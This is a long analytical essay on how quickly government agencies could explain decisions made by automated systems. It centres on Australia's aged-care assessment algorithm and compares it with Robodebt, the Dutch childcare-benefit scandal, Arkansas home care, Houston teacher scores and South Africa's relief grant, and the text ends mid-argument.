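
Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the pilot data but not the model, considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. It treated the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision as an important limit on its opinion. Its brief did not cover whether the system was good enough to make that decision without one.

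Early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department withdrew it before the launch (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). A new edition of the assessment manual, issued on 31 October 2025, limited overrides to short-term programmes and residential care. Officials prepared a script for phoning the assessment organisations that day. The Act commenced the next morning (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The override button stayed in the software, and the department said it would monitor who used it. The software therefore still offered a discretion that the department believed the law had removed, whereas the job-seeker system had ignored a discretion that the law gave officers.

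This makes 1 November 2025 the best-supported $t_0$ for the binding system. The true start may be earlier, because advisory systems count too. The department says more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the classification algorithm. If assessors relied on the algorithm's results from July 2024, as the department had planned, every lag below is 16 months too short.

### A year of complaints and inquiries

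On 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The name recalls Robodebt, the unlawful debt-recovery scheme. In mid-April the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

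Others thought the investigation was too narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the investigation would cover complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself. MND Australia is a group for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress quickly. Its *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for an examination of the algorithm.

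The government made some concessions in the middle of the year. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. In July it said assessors could refer complex cases to the department when the funding level did not seem to match a person's needs. On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm, and ten days later, according to Social Mag, the government announced a further review route for certain decisions. This is apparently the route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027.

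On 26 October, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and made ten recommendations. His investigation went well beyond individual complaints. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays an account in *The Guardian*, lists failures to enforce quality control in the assessors' contracts and to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. But Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so MND Australia's question is still open.

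In late November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations on the home-care programme. One was to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during assessments, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which should reach parliament in the first half of 2027.

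### When the department could explain a result

On 19 October 2025, thirteen days before the launch, an official wrote to colleagues that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official added that the rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but not the regression equations in the third. A year later the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. Both descriptions can be right, because the department had equations that the public couldn't see.

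A department that holds the equations can explain any classification if it also keeps the assessor's answers and the version of the algorithm that processed them. It probably keeps the answers, because assessors type them into the tool and past decisions appear in an online portal. Whether it keeps every version is less certain, since it has promised to review and update the algorithm regularly. Measured to this end point, the lag may be zero, but the department has not published a test on a sample of past decisions to confirm it.

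A department may be able to explain a classification without being able to justify it. Anderson's harshest finding was that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He added that it had not understood what framework it was meant to create.

The emails fit this finding. Less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still exchanging example scenarios for the team that would review contested decisions, and one warned that the draft instructions had an "authority issue". The department blacked out much of the exchange before releasing it, so we can only guess at the exact problem. Still, officials could have known how the software reached level 3 without knowing whether the law let anyone choose level 4.

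### When the affected person had an explanation

Suppose Joan's aunt, Margaret, applies for home care. In an invented and much simplified version of the calculation, the first two layers give her 40 points and the third adds points for two compounding factors:

$$s = 40 + 6f + 3a,$$

where $f$ is 1 if she has had a recent fall, $a$ is 1 if she lives alone, and each is otherwise 0. Level 4 starts at 45 points. The assessor records that Margaret lives alone but misses her fall, so she scores 43 and gets level 3. With the fall she would have scored 49 and reached level 4.

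Margaret would know at once what to contest if she could see both the equation and the recorded answers. If she knows only that "compounding factors" count, she might use her appeal to describe how lonely she is, which the calculation already includes. The equation alone wouldn't show her that the assessor left out the fall.

Real applicants seem closer to the second position. The critics in Hindustan Times write that people often don't know the reasoning behind the scores that set their funding. HelloCare (2026) reports that a bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, would require notices to explain how the tool was used, which suggests that the law doesn't already require it. The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's recommendation to provide plain-language explanations and a way to seek review. Thirteen months after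 the launch, there is no confirmed date on which every new decision came with an explanation its recipient could use.

The October publication also came too late for most applicants to use in a review. Applicants have 28 days after receiving their notice to request a review, so the deadline for anyone notified before 8 September 2026 passed before the department released its information about the algorithm. Ruston's bill would give everyone assessed since the launch, including these people, a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got it wrong.

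### When an outsider could check one

The period from 1 November 2025 to 6 October 2026 is 339 days, or a little over 11 months. This is the shortest defensible lag for outsiders, and the actual lag may be longer. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but left open whether experts outside the department could use it to work out a person's result. The release also concerned the classification algorithm, while the priority algorithm decides how long people wait. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An expert would need the priority rules too to check that decision.

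If the independent review is the first successful outside check, the lag will be 14 to 20 months, depending on when in the first half of 2027 the review appears.

| Who needs the explanation | Best evidence | Lag from 1 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The department | It held the equations before the launch | Possibly zero, but untested |
| The affected person | No confirmed date for usable explanations | At least 13 months |
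| An outside expert | Some rules published on 6 October 2026 | At least 11 months |

Based on the second and third rows, the department would have completed roughly 186,000 assessments in the 339 days before it published anything about the classification algorithm, assuming the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 a year. Not all of them would have led to a home-care classification.

The delay for outsiders probably had more to do with the department's willingness to explain than its ability to. The official who wrote the October 2025 email was responding to the part of the royal commission's recommendation about independent expert scrutiny, and said such scrutiny was possible. The department published its information 50 weeks later. Those weeks may not count as accountability lag under the default definition, which requires only that the agency itself can reconstruct its decisions. For Margaret,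 the effect was much the same as if the department had been unable to explain them, though it may only have had to put a document on its website.

Reproducing a result would also not show that it was right. An expert could confirm that Margaret's answers produce 43 points and level 3, and still not know whether level 3 pays for the care she needs. The department has cited its 2023 trials and the 2024–25 assessments in support of the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. That probably explains why a Senate hearing was told, according to Liao, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, although the department had 22,002 trial assessments.

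### What the review figures can establish

By July 2026 people had made 989 requests for review since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to Liao. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

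The four reported outcomes add up to only 541, which leaves 65 requests unaccounted for. Of the 224 requests known to have ended in a ruling on the decision, the department changed 59%. That share would fall to 46% if it affirmed all 65 missing cases and rise to 68% if it changed them all, so in either case it changed a large share of the decisions that reviewers considered.

None of these percentages is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. At the 2024–25 rate, the department would have completed about 117,000 assessments in the first seven months, so fewer than one in a hundred led to a review request. Most people may have been satisfied, but some may have seen no point in challenging a score they couldn't interpret. The 215 withdrawals could include both people who gave up and people who got what they wanted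 informally.

It is also unclear what the reviewers corrected. If section 81-10 binds them as it binds delegates, they could change a level only by changing the answers behind it. Many of the 132 changes would then reflect faults in the interview, like Margaret's missing fall, rather than faults in the equations. A breakdown by cause would settle this and be more useful than the totals.

### The case for taking the override away

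The department's main argument is that two people with similar abilities and needs should receive the same funding, whichever assessor they see. It also points out that money for aged care is limited, so an assessor who raises one person's level leaves less for others. In its internal answers to likely questions, the department applied the rule to everyone, including First Nations people, for whom it suggested culturally appropriate questionnaires instead of an override.

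This argument is serious because free use of an override could reward people whose families argue well, and in the job-seeker system, a lot can depend on explaining oneself to a stranger. But a fixed formula guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same level. Two assessors can still record different answers about the same person.

The formula can also be consistently wrong. This was the problem with motor neurone disease, where the tool could treat every fast-deteriorating patient alike and still underestimate the needs of them all. The critics in Hindustan Times say there is no public evidence that the assessments predict the care people turn out to need. Experts instead estimated how much support each set of answers called for. The critics also say that the errors of 11 questionnaires compound when the tool combines them, but this objection is weaker because assessors use only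 the questionnaires that apply and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at its use as a prescriptive algorithm.

In March, Rae said the tool was "doing a good job". By October, he and the health minister, Mark Butler, had conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

A ban on overrides may also make the records less trustworthy. An assessor who thinks level 3 is plainly wrong can't change it, but she can still change the answers that produced it, for example by recording a stumble as a fall. The department could then reproduce the decision exactly from a record of a fall that never happened. When assessors could override the result, they were asked for a reason, so they could disagree openly, and a few hundred such reasons about one disease would have been an early warning. The temptation to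 adjust answers is obvious, but there is no evidence of how often assessors do it.

### Overriding a result and explaining it

Public argument about the tool has mostly concerned the power to override it. An agency can have that power without being able to explain its decisions, or the reverse. Joan's office with the published formula could forbid its clerks to depart from the formula and still show any claimant exactly how it calculated her supplement. An office with an uninterpretable risk score could let clerks ignore the score whenever they liked and still be unable to explain why it was 0.83.

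One part of Ruston's bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result, and another would require the notices to explain how the tool was used. Parliament could pass either part without the other. The online petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

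Each of the government's own measures also helps either to explain results or to change them. Publishing rules on 6 October made results easier to explain but gave nobody the power to change them. The referral route announced in July and the review route planned for January 2027 could change some people's results, but neither explains the original result. The Ombudsman wants the law changed so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department has only "noted" that recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

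An override can even lengthen the lag if nobody plans for it. Suppose a delegate raises Margaret from level 3 to level 5 and gives the reason as "clinical judgement". Before the override, the department could have explained her funding with an equation and a list of her answers. Now only the delegate knows part of the explanation. If Margaret's neighbour, who gave the same answers, stays at level 3 and asks why, the department will need to know what the delegate saw in Margaret's case that the equation didn't include.

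## What contested decisions have exposed in other systems

If Margaret's neighbour asks why he stayed at level 3, he may be the first person to need an answer. An office can issue decisions for years without finding out whether it can explain any of them, as long as nobody objects. Testers run invented cases through the software, and auditors may compare totals, but neither has to explain what happened to a particular person. A challenge to a decision concerns one person and one date, and usually comes with a deadline.

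Some ways of contesting a decision require much less explanation from the state than others. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that the Australian tribunal hearing appeals against federal decisions makes a fresh decision on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never had. This helps the person appealing, but the tribunal can restore her payment without anybody learning why the software stopped it. A court reviewing whether a decision was lawful must examine the original decision, and it can usually make officials produce documents. Most of what outsiders know about the following five systems came from courts or from inquiries with similar powers.

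### Robodebt and the missing law

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to find people on benefits who had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared this average with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked her to prove that she had reported correctly. If she couldn't, it demanded money back, sometimes for periods as far back as 2010–11.

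Averaging works only for people with steady wages. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. His average is

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000,$$

so the software would infer that he had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that this method did not comply with the Social Security Act and often gave inaccurate results.

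The department could easily reconstruct such a debt, since any official with the tax figure could repeat the division. But it lacked a legal basis for the debt, and some officials had reason to know this before the scheme began. Lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the department, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services during the preparation of the cabinet proposal in 2015. According to the Royal Commission, the proposal that reached ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles.

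People started winning appeals against robodebts early. Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, dates the first tribunal decisions questioning the scheme to 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining what was wrong with it. The Goulburn Post reports his view that people on benefits had no duty to supply payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was too weak as evidence. The department never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unenforceable, although Carney said it normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy.

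The department didn't appeal the cases it lost, so it could correct one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions became public. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Department of Social Services was "shielded from the adverse publicity" that would otherwise have followed. The newspaper also reports that the tribunal accepted averaging in 114 other decisions, so an official who wanted to believe in the scheme could find support.

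Even Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of internal reviews, had never read a key 2017 robodebt ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department received about 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, which makes her omission easier to understand, but someone should have been picking out the decisions that affected thousands of other people.

An outside investigation made things worse. The Department of Social Services paused the scheme for repairs in January 2017 and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

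Litigation in 2019 finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court that February, but the department recalculated it as zero and the case ended without a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato then brought a second case. In September the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and in November the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. It also promised to cancel the existing debts and repay what it had collected.

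Counts of the people affected by Robodebt vary. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people. Its total is larger, probably because it includes debts that people never paid. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims but doesn't define "victim". The government reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion in 2020, but the public got a full account only when the Royal Commission reported in July 2023.

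### Unexplained risk scores in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that caseworkers who received high-scoring files got no information about why the scores were high. They therefore began their checks with an unexplained suspicion, and could not have told an applicant why the authority had picked her file.

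In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model had discriminated by using whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. O'Sullivan (2026) says in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the system also penalised low incomes. The regulator had established what kind of information the model used, but not why the model picked a particular family in a particular month. It is unclear how many selections the tax authority could have reproduced by 2020.

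Parents were objecting by 2014 at the latest, but they were contesting demands for repayment rather than the model's score, which they had never seen. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Many came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, so this total doesn't show how many people the model selected. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020, the government resigned the next month, and the state offered recognised victims €30,000 each.

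### Coding errors in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person should get from the state. That January the state's human services department began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, with a fixed number of hours for each group. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people in her position, first in federal court and then in state court.

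According to press accounts of the litigation, witnesses and lawyers discovered the errors when they had to examine how the software had handled particular people's cases. The supplier had installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Nobody had noticed because 32 hours looks like an ordinary result. The rules were readable, and an official who had worked through a few real cases by hand could probably have found the mistakes before the launch.

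In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice, not because of the errors. The state later moved to another method. If the lawyers had raised only the question of notice, the department could have lost the case and still learned nothing about its code.

### Vendor secrecy in Houston

Houston's school district scored teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. The district used them to award bonuses from about 2007, and later in appraisals and dismissals. A teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

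The federal judge's May 2017 opinion describes a district that could not check its own evidence. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the teachers or the district. The district conceded that it didn't verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far greater access to the code.

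The district also said that recalculating one teacher's score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. An office that checks Joan's income against a limit can rerun her case without affecting her neighbour's. But when a system compares people with one another, the office may need to keep the data of everyone in the comparison to reconstruct one person's result.

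The judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, though he did not find that any score was wrong. He reasoned that if a secret method is incompatible with fair procedure, the court should overturn the policy of using it rather than make SAS reveal it. The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to end teachers' contracts on the basis of scores that nobody could verify. The district employed about 12,000 teachers, though not all of them taught subjects that produced a score.

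The settlement protected the teachers' jobs without telling any of them how SAS had calculated their scores. SAS could have ended the lag at any time by disclosing its formula. In the Mail & Guardian, Joseph and Moloto argue that African governments have a similar problem because they buy finished software they can't audit, and vendors then use intellectual property clauses to avoid disclosure. They make this argument in general terms, without a documented decision to support it, whereas the Houston district admitted the facts.

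### The grant that turned deposits into income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without an income during the pandemic. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vetted applicants by computer from the start. By the end of May it had checked more than 3.5 million people against records of other grants, unemployment insurance and student aid, and paid 116,867 of them, according to SASSA (2020).

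SASSA's first explanation of its refusals was wrong. After many complaints, it said on 18 June that most rejected applicants were already on the unemployment insurance database or qualified for that insurance, and advised them to contact the labour department (SAnews' *SASSA clarifies rejected R350 grant applications* (2020)). Twelve days later, it announced that it had rechecked these refusals against an updated database and that 85% of those refused qualified for the grant.

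By the agency's own figures, close to half of the applications processed by early June had failed, and over 70% of those had failed on this ground. The share of applicants it had wrongly refused was therefore roughly

$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 \approx 0.3.$$

The agency did not yet have an appeals process when it found the error. It noticed because the number of refusals looked too high. It approved the people it had wrongly refused but kept using the same kind of database.

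In January 2025 a High Court judge recorded both sides' agreement that the government databases were unreliable (Twala, 2025). People remained listed after the money or support in question had stopped, and SASSA did not check why a name was there. SASSA also asked banks how much money had entered an applicant's account that month, and refused anyone who had received more than R624, whatever the money was for. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who loses the grant because they received relatives' contributions towards an aunt's funeral.

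The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a scheme of this size and a necessary protection against fraud. Twala agreed that the risk of abuse was huge but found the check unfair and unreasonable. He pointed out that SASSA itself had called it blunt and inhumane in its reports.

Appeals could do little about such errors. From August 2021 applicants appealed online, and the rules barred them from submitting new evidence. If the funeral money took an applicant over the limit the first time, it would do so again on appeal, however good her explanation. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the campaigners' figures that 33% of applicants were wrongly excluded by database errors and that 99% of appeals failed. An official who looked only at the appeal results would have concluded that SASSA was almost never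 wrong. The campaigners' figures come from one side in the case, but a research unit's 2021 estimate, which the judgment cites, put false rejections at a similar 35%.

Black Sash, a civil society organisation, had brought an earlier lawsuit in June 2022, challenging a cut in the income limit from R595 to R350 and other restrictive rules. In a settlement, the government agreed to raise the limit to R624, but the automated checks remained. The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants had to bring a new case in July 2023.

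In January 2025 Twala declared the database checks, the bank check, the ban on new evidence and the online-only application process unconstitutional. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. He gave the government leave to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness", allAfrica reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had still not ruled in late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government says the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). Much of that would presumably pay for a larger grant and more recipients, so the figure does not show what better record-keeping would cost.

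Nobody knows how many people the automated checks wrongly excluded. When new rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell within a month from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the updated digital process, but the automated checks can account for only part of it, because the government cut the income limit at the same time and applications also fell by almost half.

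### The dates side by side

An official account counts as adequate in the table once a court, regulator, inquiry or the agency itself has told the public enough to understand what was wrong with the decisions or how the system reached them. An agency may be able to reconstruct its decisions long before that, as in Robodebt, so the intervals are not accountability lags under the default definition. A question mark shows an uncertain date.

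| System | First automated decision | First formal contest | First adequate official account | Interval from first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015, perhaps April (?) | 2016 (?) | July 2023 | About 8 years |
| Dutch childcare-benefit model | 2013 | 2014 (?) | July 2020, in part | About 7 years |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | 2016 | During litigation, 2016–18 (?) | At most about 2½ years |
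| Houston teacher scores | 2007 (?) | 2014 (?) | None for any score | No end |
| South African grant | May 2020 | 2020 (?) | January 2025, under appeal | 4 years 8 months |
| Australian job-seeker penalties | July 2018 | Unknown | August 2025, for one power | 7 years 1 month |
| Australian aged-care tool | November 2025 (?) | By July 2026 (?) | October 2026, in part | At least 11 months |

Some of these choices are debatable. Robodebt's interval falls to about four and a half years if the government's November 2019 concession counts as an explanation, but people learned from it that their debts were unlawful and little about how officials had kept the scheme going. In South Africa, SASSA's June 2020 statement adequately explained one database error, but not the vetting as a whole.

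The dates of first contest are the least reliable in the table. They mark the earliest known challenge, and people had probably complained to each agency before that. Outsiders can find lawsuits in public records, but they often can't find any record of a phone call or an internal review.

### Two appeals for every hundred mistakes

Suppose that 10% of the 400 decisions Joan's office makes each week are wrong. Over 60 weeks that comes to 2,400 people. If 2% of them appeal, the office receives 48 well-founded appeals, and if it settles 40 of those by simply restoring the payment, eight remain for the tribunal to decide. In general, the number of rulings is

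$$R = W \times a \times (1 - s),$$

where $W$ is the number of wrong decisions, $a$ the share of those people who appeal and $s$ the share of their appeals that the office settles. Here, $a$ is 0.02 and $s$ is five sixths.

Joan's office makes 40 wrong decisions a week, but an appeal that will end in a ruling arrives only once every seven or eight weeks. Australia's federal tribunal took an average of 38 weeks to resolve a case in 2023–24. At that speed, the first ruling would reach the office around week 46, after about 1,800 wrong decisions. Someone would then have to recognise that the claimant's case was connected to the others.

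The 48 people who appealed are also unlikely to resemble the 2,352 who didn't. Suppose that an old data file has cost 2,000 people 20 pounds a month each, while a rounding error in the date of birth has cost 400 people their whole supplement. Only ten people in the first group appeal, compared with 38 in the second. A manager reading the appeals would see mostly date-of-birth cases and fix that error first. The data file problem would seem rare, even though it caused five sixths of the mistakes.

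People with the most to lose may also be the least able to appeal. Most applicants to the Australian tribunal have no lawyer. Welfare appeals are free, but an application in some other areas costs up to A$3,496. A person who doesn't know software misread her bank account may reasonably assume the office was right.

Settling is tempting for the office because restoring one payment costs less than paying an engineer for a week, and it is often good for the claimant too. But a file can be marked "settled" without recording what went wrong. The department did much the same with Masterton's debt, and in South Africa the Black Sash settlement changed a number in the rules while the checks continued as before.

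Agencies seem to learn less from appeals than they could. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies that account for most of the tribunal's work and found that they could make better use of data on outcomes, particularly from cases that settled. In many cases the agency only sent in the documents and did not appear at the hearing. Agencies sometimes left appeals to fairly junior lawyers and treated each result as relevant only to the person who had appealed.

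An agency may also understand a ruling and decline to follow it. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on the Department of Social Services' method for recalculating another group of debts. That October the department announced it would review those debts under its own reading of the law. This time it stated its position publicly, so critics could challenge it.

### Whether the appeals worked

These cases could equally be evidence that appeals work. Carney identified the flaw in Robodebt, lawyers exposed the coding errors in Arkansas, and teachers in Houston won protection from scores they couldn't check. It seems odd to call challenges a poor way to find errors when they uncovered so many of these problems.

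Complaints can be a fairly good warning when people lose something large and obvious and one organisation hears from enough of them. The dates support this view best in Arkansas, where the lawsuit began in the algorithm's first year and the errors came out within about two more. Dobbs knew at once that she had lost 24 hours of help a week, and Legal Aid had many clients with the same complaint. The Ombudsman also acted quickly on the aged-care tool, announcing an investigation less than six months after the tool's results became binding.

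Robodebt is much harder to count as a success. Carney explained the legal problem in March 2017, but the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, two years and eight months later. His rulings helped the people who had appealed to him. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, it said the rulings could have helped everyone if the department had either followed them or appealed against them.

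In the Netherlands, the regulator's findings about the model came six years after the parents' early objections. In South Africa, individual appeals seem to have done almost nothing to expose the checks, because the rules prevented applicants from explaining their deposits. Two organisations had to challenge the whole system in court. The case took 18 months from filing to judgment, and the result is still uncertain. SASSA's own recheck in June 2020 took less than a month and overturned more refusals than any single appeal could have.

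Most of the successful contests therefore relied on more than a claimant's determination. Legal aid lawyers, a union or a campaign group gathered similar cases, and a court could demand evidence that an ordinary complaints officer would never have asked for. A right of appeal doesn't provide any of this by itself, but it gives such groups somewhere to start. Without it, the department might have faced no pressure over Robodebt.

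### Failures that became famous

These seven systems cannot show how common long lags are, because they are well known only because something went badly wrong and somebody proved it. A benefits office that stores every input and can explain any decision within a day is unlikely to make the news, so long lags look more common than they are. But an office that has lost all its records may also escape notice if the people it wrongly refused never find out. Missing those cases makes long lags look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

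The well-known faults also probably lasted longer than most. The longer a fault lasts, the more people it harms, and the more likely a court or royal commission is to examine it. SASSA's wrong explanation of June 2020 lasted 12 days. If the agency had also repaired its vetting that month, few people outside South Africa would know about the case.

Estimating how common long lags are would require a sample of systems chosen without regard to whether they had failed. A researcher could pick 40 at random from Canada's register of 409 federal systems and ask the department running each one to reconstruct ten decisions from the previous month.

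## Whether a state should be able to explain before it decides

However common long lags turn out to be, an agency with a new system ready to launch has to choose whether to wait until it can reconstruct the system's decisions. The argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. A state that imposes a burden on a person owes her reasons for it.
2. They must be the reasons it acted on.
3. An agency that cannot reconstruct a decision cannot supply those reasons.
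4. So an agency should not let a system impose burdens until it can reconstruct the system's decisions.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people shouldn't knowingly make themselves unable to meet a future obligation. For example, a landlord who must return a deposit in June shouldn't gamble it away in March, even though he doesn't owe it yet. Similarly, Joan's office may not owe her an explanation until it stops her payment, but if it launches software that can't save her income figure, it won't be able to give her one when she asks.

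Being able to reconstruct a decision is only a minimum. An office with a perfect log of a learned model would meet it and still be unable to say why Joan scored 0.83. Anyone who accepts that the state owes her reasons should probably want a stricter rule that also requires the office to be able to explain its decisions. Some objections count much more against the stricter rule than against the minimum.

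### Reasons for one person or checks on thousands

Most people on benefits presumably care more about getting the right amount than about getting an explanation. A state could promise them accuracy instead, and prove it by checking decisions in bulk.

There is a good case for an early audit. Suppose again that 10% of the 400 decisions Joan's office makes each week are wrong. An auditor who investigates 400 random cases in week 4 will find about 40 mistakes and can estimate the error rate to within three percentage points. If the office then fixes the cause, about 1,700 fewer people will get a wrong decision before the first tribunal ruling in week 46.

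Bulk checks can also find faults that don't show up in single explanations. If the software matched people with foreign surnames to the wrong tax record three times as often as everyone else, each of their letters would still cite an income above the limit. Somebody would have to compare the groups to notice the difference. The people affected are unlikely to do so, since many, as Smith points out, don't know their rights, let alone when someone has infringed them.

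But an error rate of 10% doesn't tell Joan whether the decision about her was wrong, so she can't use it to contest that decision. Loi and Spielkamp also defend a duty to give reasons even when doing so doesn't improve results. They imagine a company that supplies software to a government and quietly builds in principles sounder than the government's own. The community is better off, but it is no longer governing itself, because nobody can hold the company's chief executive to account. They concede that some readers will find this argument unpersuasive if the public lacks the interest or skill to use the information.

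The practical reply is stronger, I think it fair to say, than the philosophical one, because the bulk checker needs records as well.

An auditor who visits a claimant can discover that a payment was wrong, but to find out why, the auditor needs the income figure and the version of the rules that the software used. The objection therefore applies to relying on letters alone, but hardly at all to reconstructing the decision.

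### The standard for human officials

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, 2019) argues that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Nobody expects a judge to describe the activity of her neurons when she explains a decision. She explains it in terms of her beliefs and aims, and much of her thinking is hidden even from her. People who demand an account of a model's inner workings are therefore asking for more than any official could provide.

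This is a weak objection to the minimum rule. To reconstruct Joan's decision, the office needs to know which figure it used, which rule it applied and who signed, and a decent paper file would contain all of that. An official who threw the figure away would be just as much at fault. Loi and Spielkamp similarly doubt that AI raises wholly new accountability problems, and treat them as problems of delegation.

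The objection is much stronger against the stricter rule. A caseworker's feeling that a claimant's story doesn't add up may be no easier to explain than a score of 0.83, so a state that lets her refuse a claim on that feeling needs a reason to ban the model. One reason is scale. Her quirks affect only her own cases, and a colleague might decide differently, whereas a model repeats the same quirk in every office that uses it. That seems a fair reason to be stricter with software that decides thousands of cases, but a weaker one for a tool that three people use.

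An automated decision can be explained without the software having a mind, which answers a different worry, that software has no reasons at all. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, Daly describes a 2018 Australian tax case, *Pintarich*, in which most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no "mental process of reaching a conclusion" lay behind it. But Joan's payment has stopped whether or not a court would call that a decision, and she wants to know which criteria the office built into the software and which facts the software applied them to.

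### When the office can work the reasons out

An agency may reply that when its formula is public, a clerk can work out the reasons from Joan's payslip without any record.

That works only if the payment matches the calculation, and Joan's did not. An agency can therefore give reasons for a simple decision that went right without reconstructing it. It does need to reconstruct a decision that went wrong, and it can't know in advance which decisions those will be. A plausible reason written afterwards would not be enough, as the courts explained in *Chenery* and *Ermakov*.

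### People who need the money now

The most serious objection to waiting until a state can explain its decisions is that some people can't wait. South Africa's grant agency checked more than 3.5 million applicants in its first month, during a pandemic. If it had spent a year perfecting its records first, people would have gone without food.

Whether a delay does more harm than a hasty launch depends on the numbers. Suppose that officials can handle 250 of the 400 cases that reach Joan's office each week, while the software could handle them all, and that engineers need eight weeks to build a proper log. If the office waits for the log, the queue grows by 150 people a week, and together they spend

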